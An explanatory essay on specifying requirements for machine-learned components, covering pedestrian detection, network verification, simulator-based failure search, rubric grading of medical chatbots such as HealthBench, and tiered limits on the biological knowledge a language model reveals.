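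Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with radar and laser sensors, because anything solid counts as an obstacle. They can't do this for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". If a car only has to avoid hitting people, the obstacle requirement is enough, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. But the car needs to recognise pedestrians when a collision is unavoidable and it has to choose between hitting a person and hitting a bin.

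### Legs, a torso and a head

Salay and Czarnecki tried to define at least part of the concept. They started with a sufficient condition, meaning that anything that meets it is a pedestrian: an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up. In logic, they write this as

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

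Here I is the image and ∃ means "there exist". The last two parts stop a program from counting the same leg or arm twice. The formula already leaves out some of the original meaning. It doesn't connect the head to the body or require the figure to stand, so a headless shop dummy with a head lying beside it would qualify.

That slip is easy to correct. A deeper problem is that a program can apply the formula only if it can already find legs, arms, torsos and heads, which are as hard to define as pedestrians. A leg may be in jeans, under a long coat or half hidden by a parked car. Defining a leg as a thigh, a knee and a foot adds three more words to define. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a similar problem in cognitive science. They suggest replacing the formula with a jointed wire-frame figure that a program can fit directly to an image, but developers still have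 to train the figure partly from examples.

The condition also misses many pedestrians, including people in wheelchairs, people with one arm and anyone whose head is behind a lamp post. Salay and Czarnecki therefore add the necessary condition that every pedestrian should be less than 8 feet tall. They say both conditions hold only with high likelihood. A complete shop dummy meets the first, and a performer on stilts can fail the second.

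An incomplete definition can still be useful as a fallback. When the trained detector has low confidence about an object, the car can apply the height rule and treat anything under 8 feet as a pedestrian. The rule would be absurd for general use because it also covers bins and post boxes, but here it makes the car behave cautiously. It doesn't help when the detector is wrong with high confidence.

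### Listing the forms a pedestrian can take

Developers can also list the variations a concept covers and check whether their data includes them. Rahimi, Guo and colleagues proposed this in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (2019). They wanted an agreed benchmark for concepts such as "pedestrian" that would expose gaps in a dataset or a trained model.

In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian* (2021), Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues built such a benchmark from what people write. They collected 1,207 words associated with "pedestrian" from digitised books, dictionaries and similar sources, and kept the 303 most closely related. They then searched Twitter for "pedestrian" together with these words, retrieved about 1.3 million tweets, and extracted simple statements of who did what to whom. The resulting network has 78 terms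 joined by 339 relations.

One of the terms was "wheelchair". The researchers checked five widely used image datasets and found no wheelchairs in four of them. They collected photographs of wheelchair users by hand, added them to a training set and retrained a detector, which then recognised pedestrians more accurately. A list of terms can therefore reveal an important gap in the data, which a developer can address without defining "pedestrian".

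The weakness is that people write about what is newsworthy, which may not be what a camera needs to recognise. The researchers' topics include a collapsing bridge and an accident involving an Uber car, and the verbs that link "pedestrian" with "freeway" include "killed", "hit" and "filmed". Someone crouching to tie a shoelace is a much more ordinary sight, but people are less likely to tweet about it. Barzamini and colleagues describe the network as knowledge that the public generally accepts, but they say they can't establish whether it is complete, and that asking people to judge its correctness would give subjective answers. They tested only one gap, and chose it partly because they had already seen that the datasets lacked wheelchairs.

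A list of associated words also doesn't settle which borderline cases belong to the concept. Barzamini and colleagues ask whether someone riding, carrying or standing on a bicycle is a pedestrian. The answer depends on what the car does with the label. Cyclists should have a separate label if the car uses labels to predict how fast someone will move, but the distinction hardly matters if it uses them only to decide whether to brake.

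### Using human eyesight as the standard

Developers can sometimes say what shouldn't change an answer, even when they can't say what makes it right. For example, a person is still a pedestrian in snow. The difficulty is knowing how much snow a detector should handle.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, took the limit from human eyesight. They altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise, and asked about 2,000 people online whether each picture contained a car. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and five people judged it. To compare different alterations, the researchers used a score Δ that runs from 0 (no visible damage) towards 1 (almost no visual information left). For each alteration they estimated the threshold t at which people began to make significantly more mistakes. The main requirement on a model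 f is then

accuracy of f on altered images with Δ ≤ t  ≥  accuracy of f on the originals.

A program can check this automatically, and nobody has to define a car beyond labelling the test pictures. The thresholds apply only to the kind of picture people saw, however:

| Alteration | Threshold, detailed photographs | Threshold, low-resolution photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
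| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |

A developer with a different camera, or one who wants to detect pedestrians instead of cars, would have to repeat the experiment.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested in 2022 met the requirements with 95% confidence, but they failed by very different amounts. One fell from 99.4% accuracy to 91.3% when the contrast changed, while ResNet50 fell only from 99.53% to 99.08% when noise was added. To pass with 95% confidence, a model had to beat the requirement by 1.645 times the statistical spread of its result. ResNet50's spread was 0.61 percentage points, so it would have needed an accuracy of about 100.5% on the noisy images. Since that is impossible, its failure was due more to the test than to the model.

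The requirement also sets no minimum accuracy. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model passes despite getting only a third of the original pictures and a third of the brightened ones right. A pedestrian detector that missed every wheelchair user in both clear weather and frost could also pass. The developers would have to add a separate minimum for clear pictures, and probably one for each group of pedestrians.

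Human eyesight may also be too low a standard. People drive into things in fog, and a car with radar could do better. If the requirement applies only where human vision works, it doesn't oblige the developers to use that advantage.

### Specifying the whole car

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) recommends specifying the behaviour of the whole system, without an exact specification for the learned component. For a car, the requirement might be to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving, which can be stated without mentioning pedestrians, pixels or machine learning.

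A requirement on the whole car also helps to show which detection errors matter. A car travelling at speed v that takes time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

to stop. Suppose t is half a second and a is 7 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h the car needs about 9 metres, and at 50 km/h about 21. The detector can miss a pedestrian 60 metres away for several frames without causing a collision, but missing one at 20 metres is dangerous at the higher speed. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" would be adequate at 30 km/h and useless at 50.

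The approach works best when the car can treat all objects alike, and often it can't. A driver gives a child on the kerb more room than a bollard, because the child may step into the road. If the required distance depends on what the object is, the car still has to recognise children. Developers also need some specification of what counts as an object, since a car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag will cause accidents. And when the whole car fails a test, developers can't tell from the failure alone which component to repair. Seshia and colleagues accept that testers still need some specification of the learned part, but think an approximate one could be enough.

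A car can guarantee its distance only under certain assumptions about its surroundings, and Seshia and colleagues also want it to check those assumptions while it drives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar recommendation for individual components. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", a detector should report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable, and it should be able to return "unknown". The planning software can then slow the car down when a detection is uncertain.

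### From metres to the network's numbers

Some learned components have inputs that people can define exactly, such as a distance in metres, so experts can write precise requirements for them. But developers usually rescale a network's inputs, often to numbers between 0 and 1, and the tools that prove properties of networks work on the rescaled numbers. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding gap" for the missing link between proofs about the real quantities and proofs about the rescaled numbers. Vehicle is a language in which an expert writes a requirement once, in real units, and a program translates it for the network.

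The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At each step, a small network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous one y, both in metres from the centre of the road, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never changes by more than 1 unit per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

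The network needs a requirement of its own, and Daggitt and colleagues use this one: whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25,

−1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25.

The limits follow from the physics. In their model of the car, the next position works out as

(c + 2x − y) + (change in wind) − 2 × (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error).

The first part is always less than 1.25 metres, and the other three are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25 metres. Their sum is therefore less than 3 metres, the distance from the centre of the road to its edge, so the car stays on the road. An engineer who knows about steering and wind can follow this argument without knowing anything about neural networks.

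The network, however, doesn't receive metres. Its inputs are u = (x + 4)/8 and w = (y + 4)/8, so a reading of 1 metre arrives as 0.625. Vehicle substitutes x = 8u − 4 and y = 8w − 4 into the requirement. The limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition becomes

−1.25 < c + 16u − 8w − 4 < 1.25.

A verification program then searches for values of u and w within those limits that break the condition. If none exist, the requirement holds for every possible pair of readings. If the program finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into metres so the engineer can interpret it.

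Without such a tool, somebody has to convert the values by hand, and do it again whenever the scaling changes. If the developers later changed the scaling to cover readings from −5 to 5 metres but kept the old limits, 0.90625 would stand for 4.06 metres, and the proof would be about a different requirement. Categories cause a related problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an input that is either "Yes" or "No", coded as 0 and 1. To save computing time, engineers usually let the verification program consider every number in between, so it may report a failure at 0.97, which is neither "Yes" nor "No".

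Vehicle can verify only linear conditions (sums of inputs and outputs multiplied by fixed numbers), because its verification program accepts nothing else. Developers can also use the requirement as a training penalty, but like the semantic loss, this doesn't guarantee that the network will meet the requirement. Daggitt and colleagues say that the method isn't easy to apply to computer vision, where nobody has a clear definition of correctness. The wind example has this difficulty in its assumption that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. If the sensor is a camera with a second network that recognises the edge of the road, somebody has to show that the assumption is true of that network, and "the edge of the road" is as hard to define as a pedestrian.

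### Searching for failures in a simulator

Nobody can define a pedestrian in advance, so developers can also learn from failures what they left out. REAL, a method that Bennaceur and colleagues published in June 2026, is based on this idea. Each failure leads to a change in the system, the requirement or the stated conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather in which the car should work. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

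The team first writes a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a scene from a person, an environment and a behaviour. A search program builds scenes from the grammar, runs them in a driving simulator and favours those that lead to a collision, late braking or braking for no reason. The team then checks whether each failure happened under the agreed conditions. If it did, they group it with similar failures and look for the obstacle that caused them, such as the small size of a child in the camera image. If it didn't, they treat it as a sign that the conditions need to be stated more clearly.

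In the demonstration, a standard detector trained on ordinary photographs controlled the brakes. It consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to trigger braking. It also missed them in 50% fog, which the researchers counted as a plausible driving condition. They tried four technical repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
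| Further training on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenes fell from 100% to 0% in clear weather; successful stops in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 of the failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The last repair left the detector unchanged. The car still couldn't recognise children reliably, but it slowed down even when a detection was weak. The obvious drawback is unnecessary braking, and Bennaceur and colleagues don't report how often it happened. With only 25 runs, the true collision rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%.

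Other results need similar caution. The researchers attribute the larger detector's late braking to its slower processing, but it took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so something else was probably involved. The original fog experiment used five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the retest did the same, five successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%.

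The 1,000 examples of children came from the same simulator as the tests, so the detector may have learned what this simulator's children look like. It may also have failed originally partly because it was trained on photographs and didn't recognise computer-drawn children. Either way, what counted as a "child" in the requirement depended on the simulator's graphics, and only tests with real images could show whether the repair works on real streets.

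### When narrowing the conditions becomes an excuse

As a fifth repair, the researchers spelled out the conditions and what the car guarantees in them. They set limits on visibility, specified how quickly and confidently the detector must respond, and promised different degrees of braking for different levels of uncertainty.

Narrowing the conditions never makes a requirement harder to meet, because it leaves fewer situations in which the car can fail. Suppose a car fails in 40 of 1,000 simulated crossings, and 30 of those failures occur in the 50 crossings with dense fog. Excluding dense fog cuts the failure rate from 4% to about 1% (10 of 950) without any change to the car.

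If the car measures the visibility and pulls over when fog arrives, the exclusion prevents those 30 failures and makes the streets safer. But if the exclusion exists only in a document, the car drives on and the failures still happen. This is why it matters that, as Seshia and colleagues require, the system can check its assumptions while it is running.

An exclusion for small pedestrians would not meet that condition. The car could detect that a child had taken it outside its operating conditions only by recognising the child, which it can't do. The operator also can't control who steps off the kerb in the way it can choose not to drive in fog.

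Bennaceur and colleagues' repair is close to such an exclusion, because it also clarifies how the braking guarantee depends on a pedestrian's size. This is useful if it leads a city to keep the car away from schools, but the developers would be using it as an excuse if they did nothing more, especially since further training had already removed the collisions with children in clear weather.

However, a condition that can be checked may still be hard to defend. The lender can check every file for five years of local payment history, but that restriction is much easier to defend if the lender sends recent arrivals to a loan officer who can read foreign records.

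A limit agreed before testing is more convincing than one added afterwards to exclude a failure. But a team using REAL can't rely on early limits alone, because the purpose of REAL is to find conditions that nobody had thought of. The team can guard against abuse by reporting the failure rate with and without each new exclusion, and by recording who approved it and what happens to people in the excluded situations.

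In the braking experiment, the researchers themselves decided that 50% fog was within the limits and extreme fog was outside them. They acknowledge that no real stakeholders took part. Parents whose children walk to school on foggy mornings might set the limits differently from a carmaker.

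## Turning expert judgement into scoring rubrics for language models

Physicians can usually recognise good medical advice from a chatbot, but nobody can write a formula for it, much as engineers struggle to specify what a pedestrian is. Comparing an answer's wording with a reference answer doesn't work well either, because two good answers may share few words, and a dangerous answer may differ from a good one only by the word "not". Developers therefore use rubrics, in which each criterion describes one thing a good answer does or one mistake it should avoid. Alenezi counts rubrics as part of the executable specification of a system built on a language model. Experts can't read every answer, so a second language model usually scores them.

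### From a remark to a scored item

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their 72-year-old father, who takes a blood thinner, fell this morning and hit his head. The father says he feels fine, and the user asks whether they can just keep an eye on him. A physician reads a draft answer and says, "You can't leave someone on blood thinners at home after a knock on the head."

The remark doesn't say where the father should go or how soon. A developer who wrote it down as "recommends medical attention" would give credit to an answer that suggested seeing the family doctor next week. After a follow-up question, the physician settles on a more exact wording, gives it 10 points because it matters most, and adds three more criteria:

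| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to take him to an emergency department today, even though he feels well | +10 |
| Explains that blood thinners can allow a slow bleed inside the skull with no early symptoms | +5 |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance, such as confusion or vomiting | +5 |
| Tells him to stop the blood thinner without asking a doctor | −8 |

For each criterion, the grading model reads the conversation and the answer and decides only whether the answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, which is 20 here. An answer that tells him to go to hospital and explains the bleeding, but also tells him to stop his tablets, gets (10 + 5 − 8)/20, or 35%. Without the advice about the tablets, it would get 75%.

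The criteria still leave out some of what the physician knows. They don't cover a father who lives five hours from a hospital, or one who has already refused further treatment.

### HealthBench

OpenAI used this kind of scoring in HealthBench, a test of medical advice that it released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the test contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. The conversations came partly from language models and partly from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

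Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on a treatment-planning system that uses the benchmark, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed over a year. Together they covered 49 languages and 26 medical fields. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader is GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists the five qualities the criteria cover: accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and understanding of context.

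### How far the physicians agreed

OpenAI also asked physicians to grade answers so that it could compare their verdicts with the grader's. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 of the physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Every case uses one of 34 general criteria that physicians had agreed on as a group, so the data doesn't show how far physicians agree about the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

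The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, which is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people giving verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

OpenAI reports agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, depending on the type of case, and agreement in the same range between physicians and the grader. These figures are lower than 77.5%, probably because they use macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though "not met" is rarer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on this measure overall, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73. The grader therefore agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would. That is a reasonable standard for a grader, but meeting it doesn't establish which of them is right when they differ.

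Few of the physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. Who did the grading accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information had a clearer effect:

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians didn't disagree more when medical knowledge was uncertain, perhaps because they can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed more when the conversation left out something they needed to know, such as which blood thinner the father takes. Test writers can often add the missing fact, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain.

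Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time. No one graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often this happens. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Whether the grader follows the criterion

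A grader can agree with physicians fairly often while largely ignoring the criterion, for instance by approving anything that reads like a good answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested for this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion while keeping the conversation and answer the same. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs when the answers came from the language model Gemma and 32.2% when they came from LLaMA.

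Inexact reversals may explain part of the result. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, though the researchers checked them by hand. If it changed "tells the user to go to hospital" to "tells the user to stay at home", an answer that mentioned neither would fail both criteria, and the grader would be right to keep its verdict. But such answers would have to be very common to explain the whole result. A hospital can avoid this problem when testing its own grader by using exact opposites, such as "does not tell the user to go to hospital".

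Adding more graders doesn't correct mistakes that they all make. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, warns that models grading one another can become consistent while moving away from human judgement, for example by favouring fluent answers over accurate ones. Some of their grades must still be compared with experts' grades, and the comparison should include answers that sound good but are wrong.

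### Newer versions and current scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores out of 100 for HealthBench and three related tests, including corrections from 22 September:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria agreed by a group) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
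| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, meaning that inconsistent criteria and grading may soon hide any further improvement. The models score about 95 on the agreed criteria, so some of the points missing from an overall score of 58 may reflect the preferences of the physician who wrote the rubric rather than bad advice.

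OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, introduced in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on the test, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access. About a third of the examples came from deliberate attempts to make models fail, and the test favours hard cases, so neither score measures performance in everyday work.

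Rubrics also favour long answers, which have more chances to meet the positive criteria. A physician who writes three correct sentences gets no points for anything left out. To adjust for length, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points from its models' scores on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell by 2.37 × 1.47 ≈ 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. Clinicians presumably wanted concise answers from the start, but a list of what an answer should contain doesn't measure concision.

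OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which one group of physicians wrote answers without AI and a separate panel of physicians rated them alongside answers from several models, 3,500 answers in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' on every quality it considered, including accuracy. This supports the benchmark results without relying on an automatic grader, although OpenAI ran both tests on its own product.

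### Writing criteria for a teaching chatbot

Few teams have a year to spend and 262 physicians to consult. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed three developers at a private American university building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were mostly consultants from the university's teaching centre. The first author joined the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, observed its work for 70.8 hours and interviewed both developers and experts.

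The developers had hoped to record real consultations, but recording might have discouraged lecturers from speaking openly. Instead, 18 experts typed advice to a simulated lecturer, producing just over 130 dialogues. These were too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 artificial dialogues in the same style. They were short of time and didn't evaluate these directly before using them.

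The researchers drafted scoring criteria from online guidance but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with a grading model's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves. When they disagreed with a score, they clarified the wording or the scale. They made only small edits because they couldn't rerun the grader to see whether a new wording changed the score.

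Several experts found the task confusing. They kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot, but the developers were asking whether the criteria would lead another program to score it properly. One expert asked to see the criteria in advance, to have time to relate them to everyday work. Another suggested editing the wording live and watching how the scores changed. This would probably have helped most, because it would have shown the experts how each phrase affected the scores.

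Experts tired mainly when using the simulator, which kept repeating similar questions. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time. Scoring finished conversations was also too tedious, because the experts had to read each one in full, decide which criteria applied and justify every rating. The developers took over the scoring, confident that they had learned how the experts would judge. They also adjusted the grader's instructions until its rankings were closer to the human ratings, which by then included their own. The workshops had used only about nine hours of experts' time, so much of the scoring standard reflected the developers' impression of how experts would judge.

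The technical lead also suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most of its scores were perfect. Such a criterion does not help in choosing between two models, but it may still be essential to the specification. For example, even if a chatbot never reveals what another lecturer said in confidence, the team would want to know if a later version did.

Some experts worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One described giving "all my tips and tricks" to a simulator that was, in a sense, trying to take over the job. They trusted their own university but would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts beforehand whether their contributions will be used in training, testing or the finished product, and agreeing limits on reuse. They also suggest lasting credit, such as authorship. Artificial dialogues make such promises harder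 to keep. If an expert withdrew, the team could delete that person's conversations but would struggle to tell which of the 1,000 artificial dialogues had drawn on them.

This was one team at one university, and the first author led the analysis. Other teams may organise the work better, but they will still find scoring long conversations tiring.

### Criteria that change during grading

The chatbot team wrote its criteria before the experts had scored many answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that people often can't settle their criteria this early. They watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to check whether a language model had correctly extracted names from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes automatic tests for them and asks the user to grade outputs as good or bad.

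Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept an output if most of its items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs.

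Grading also exposed disagreements that the written criteria had hidden. All the participants had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to extract nothing from "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same test, code that looked for the "#" character, which matched only the second person's intention.

"Criteria drift" can mean either correcting a flawed rule or lowering a standard to fit the model's output. The participant who wanted nothing from "#Nike" discovered that the written rule didn't express what they meant. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit the model. In the medical example, a physician who notices answers sending people to hospital for minor bruises could sensibly add a penalty for that. But a physician who changes "today" to "soon"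 because most of the answers say "soon" is fitting the standard to the models' output.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found further signs of drift in a study with domain experts and lay users, who expanded their criteria as they read outputs. It raises the question of how much of this was a genuine change in standards and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. Researchers could test this by showing similar groups of people outputs from different models and comparing their final criteria. The lay users paid more attention to clarity, format and tone than to technical correctness, so the criteria also depend on who reads the outputs.

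Reading outputs also may not produce a usable scale. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents the scoring tool Attune, argues that people must also compare outputs with different scores to find out what separates them. For example, good and mediocre answers about the father's fall might all explain the risk of bleeding, so that criterion wouldn't distinguish them. The rules must cover every answer, including odd ones.

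Whenever a criterion changes, the team should regrade the earlier answers. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. Recording why each criterion changed also helps, as does testing the final rubric on answers from a model that nobody used while writing it.

### When experts disagree

Before combining experts' verdicts, a team should find out why they differ. If one physician assumes the father takes aspirin and another assumes warfarin, naming the drug may end the disagreement. If they read "today" differently, the criterion needs a time limit. Other disagreements are about how much risk to accept, and better wording won't remove those.

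A majority vote is the simplest rule, but it needs enough voters. In the HealthBench agreement data, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement was a tie. Majority voting also treats a 3–2 decision the same as a unanimous one.

Separate rubrics make sense when each expert is right about a different setting. A physician in a city may want every patient with a given condition in hospital within the hour, while a physician in a remote clinic may prefer to phone a specialist first. The team then has to maintain two rubrics, and the chatbot has to find out where the user lives.

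A team can also keep every verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because it lets a tester distinguish a wrong answer from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. Suppose three of five physicians think an answer meets a 10-point criterion. The answer gets 10 points under a majority vote and 6 under an average, but only the full record shows that two physicians objected. Someone must still decide whether to release the model. If its advice could kill someone, one physician's objection might be enough to delay release until the other physicians have answered it, but a majority vote would be enough for questions of tone.

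Experts who agree on which criteria an answer meets can still disagree about how many points each criterion should be worth. An answer about the fall that only sends the father to hospital gets 10 of the 20 points, and so does one that only explains the bleeding and lists the warning signs. A physician who valued the three positive criteria at 6, 7 and 7 points would give the first answer 30% and the second 70%. The HealthBench agreement data can't show how common such differences are, because it records only whether an answer met each criterion. Patients might assign the points differently from physicians, for instance by giving more weight to an explanation they can understand.

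### Public input to a developer's rules

General-purpose models also answer questions on which no profession has special authority, such as how to discuss abortion or religion. OpenAI publishes its rules for such cases in a document called the Model Spec. In August 2025 it reported on a project called collective alignment, in which about 1,000 people from several countries ranked alternative answers to contested questions and explained their choices. OpenAI found that the rankings mostly agreed with what the Model Spec implied.

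OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes. They adopted some, largely as clarifications, and rejected or postponed others, including a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences. The public influenced the wording, but OpenAI kept the final decision, much as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council. The rules affect a model only after further work. According to OpenAI, training for GPT-6 Astra included many examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply to real situations. Survey participants would have to check the model's answers, as well as the revised document, to know whether their views had made any difference.

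### What a high score leaves open

Points earned on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. In the medical example, two answers both score 50%, but one sends the father to hospital and the other leaves him at home with a good explanation. Longer rubrics make this worse. If one criterion is worth 10 points and nine others are worth 5 each, an answer can fail the most important criterion and still score 45 out of 55, or 82%.

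*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can meet most criteria but rarely meet all of them in a single task. On CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model has to learn unfamiliar rules from a long document, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but met all the criteria in only 22.55% of tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one criterion, and about three quarters of those misses broke a local rule, for example on format, order or completeness. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to log faults in a stream of events. If it notices a missing event but omits the exact warning label that the document prescribes, the log is still wrong.

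Teams can reduce this problem by marking some criteria as mandatory and reporting how many answers meet all of them. For the father's fall, the physician could require every answer to recommend going to hospital and fail any answer that advises him to stop his tablets. A rubric scores only the content of answers, so teams need other tools, such as lists of excluded knowledge, to keep dangerous information out of a model's reach.

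An answer that meets every criterion satisfies the specification but may not meet the requirement, which is that the father gets treatment in time. That also depends on whether the reader acts on the answer. An answer could put "take him to an emergency department today" in its ninth paragraph and earn all 10 points, but a worried relative might stop reading after the third. To test for this, the developers would have to show the answer to people and ask what they would do next.

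## Setting limits on what a language model may know or reveal

A rubric scores what an answer contains, but some information should not reach certain users at all. Biology is the main example. Virologists study how viruses spread and change to make vaccines, and some of that knowledge could also help someone start an epidemic. Specialists may all want a public chatbot to withhold that help but define the ban differently.

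### Four states of excluded knowledge

A ban can aim at any of four states. The model may never have learned the information, or its developers may have removed it after training. The model may also hold the information but be unable to reach it in a particular use, because the operator has restricted the network for that request. Or it may hold the information and refuse to reveal it. In the last two states the model still possesses the knowledge, even though users can't get it. Each state needs a different test:

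| State | What a tester has to find out |
|---|---|
| Never learned | Does the model do no better than guessing, and does it learn the topic slowly from new material? |
| Removed after training | The same, and does the knowledge stay away after further training on unrelated text? |
| Held but unreachable | Does the model fail at the restricted setting, and does every request that should get this setting receive it? |
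| Held but refused | Does the model decline differently worded requests, and does it still do so after each update? |

A refusal shows only that a request was unsuccessful. In 2026, researchers ran the same biology questions on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, a few weeks apart, and the share it refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. Nearly all the refusals in the second run came from the software through which users reach the model, compared with none in the first. Google had apparently changed the safeguards around the model, so the rise in refusals is not evidence about what the model knows.

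Testers who want to know what a model can do have to separate its ability from its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government evaluators, did this for a Chinese model. According to TechInformed, the evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models used for comparison, and separately found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

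### How specialists drew three tiers

The Gemini figures come from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The team defined three tiers of biological knowledge, then listed themes within each tier and categories within each theme. Fifteen specialists with doctorates in fields such as virology and microbiology wrote 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the set only if the reviewers agreed on it. Language models then rated the approved prompts for qualities such as detail and practicality, and the specialists wrote more prompts where they found gaps.

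| Tier | Content | Prompts | General users | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | The few topics most useful for causing a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research | Laboratory knowledge with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and general or well-known facts about risky subjects | 144 | Answer | Answer |

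This means the model should refuse 398 prompts from general users and answer 144. Marshall and colleagues would make one exception in the top tier, for carefully vetted people who check whether the limits work.

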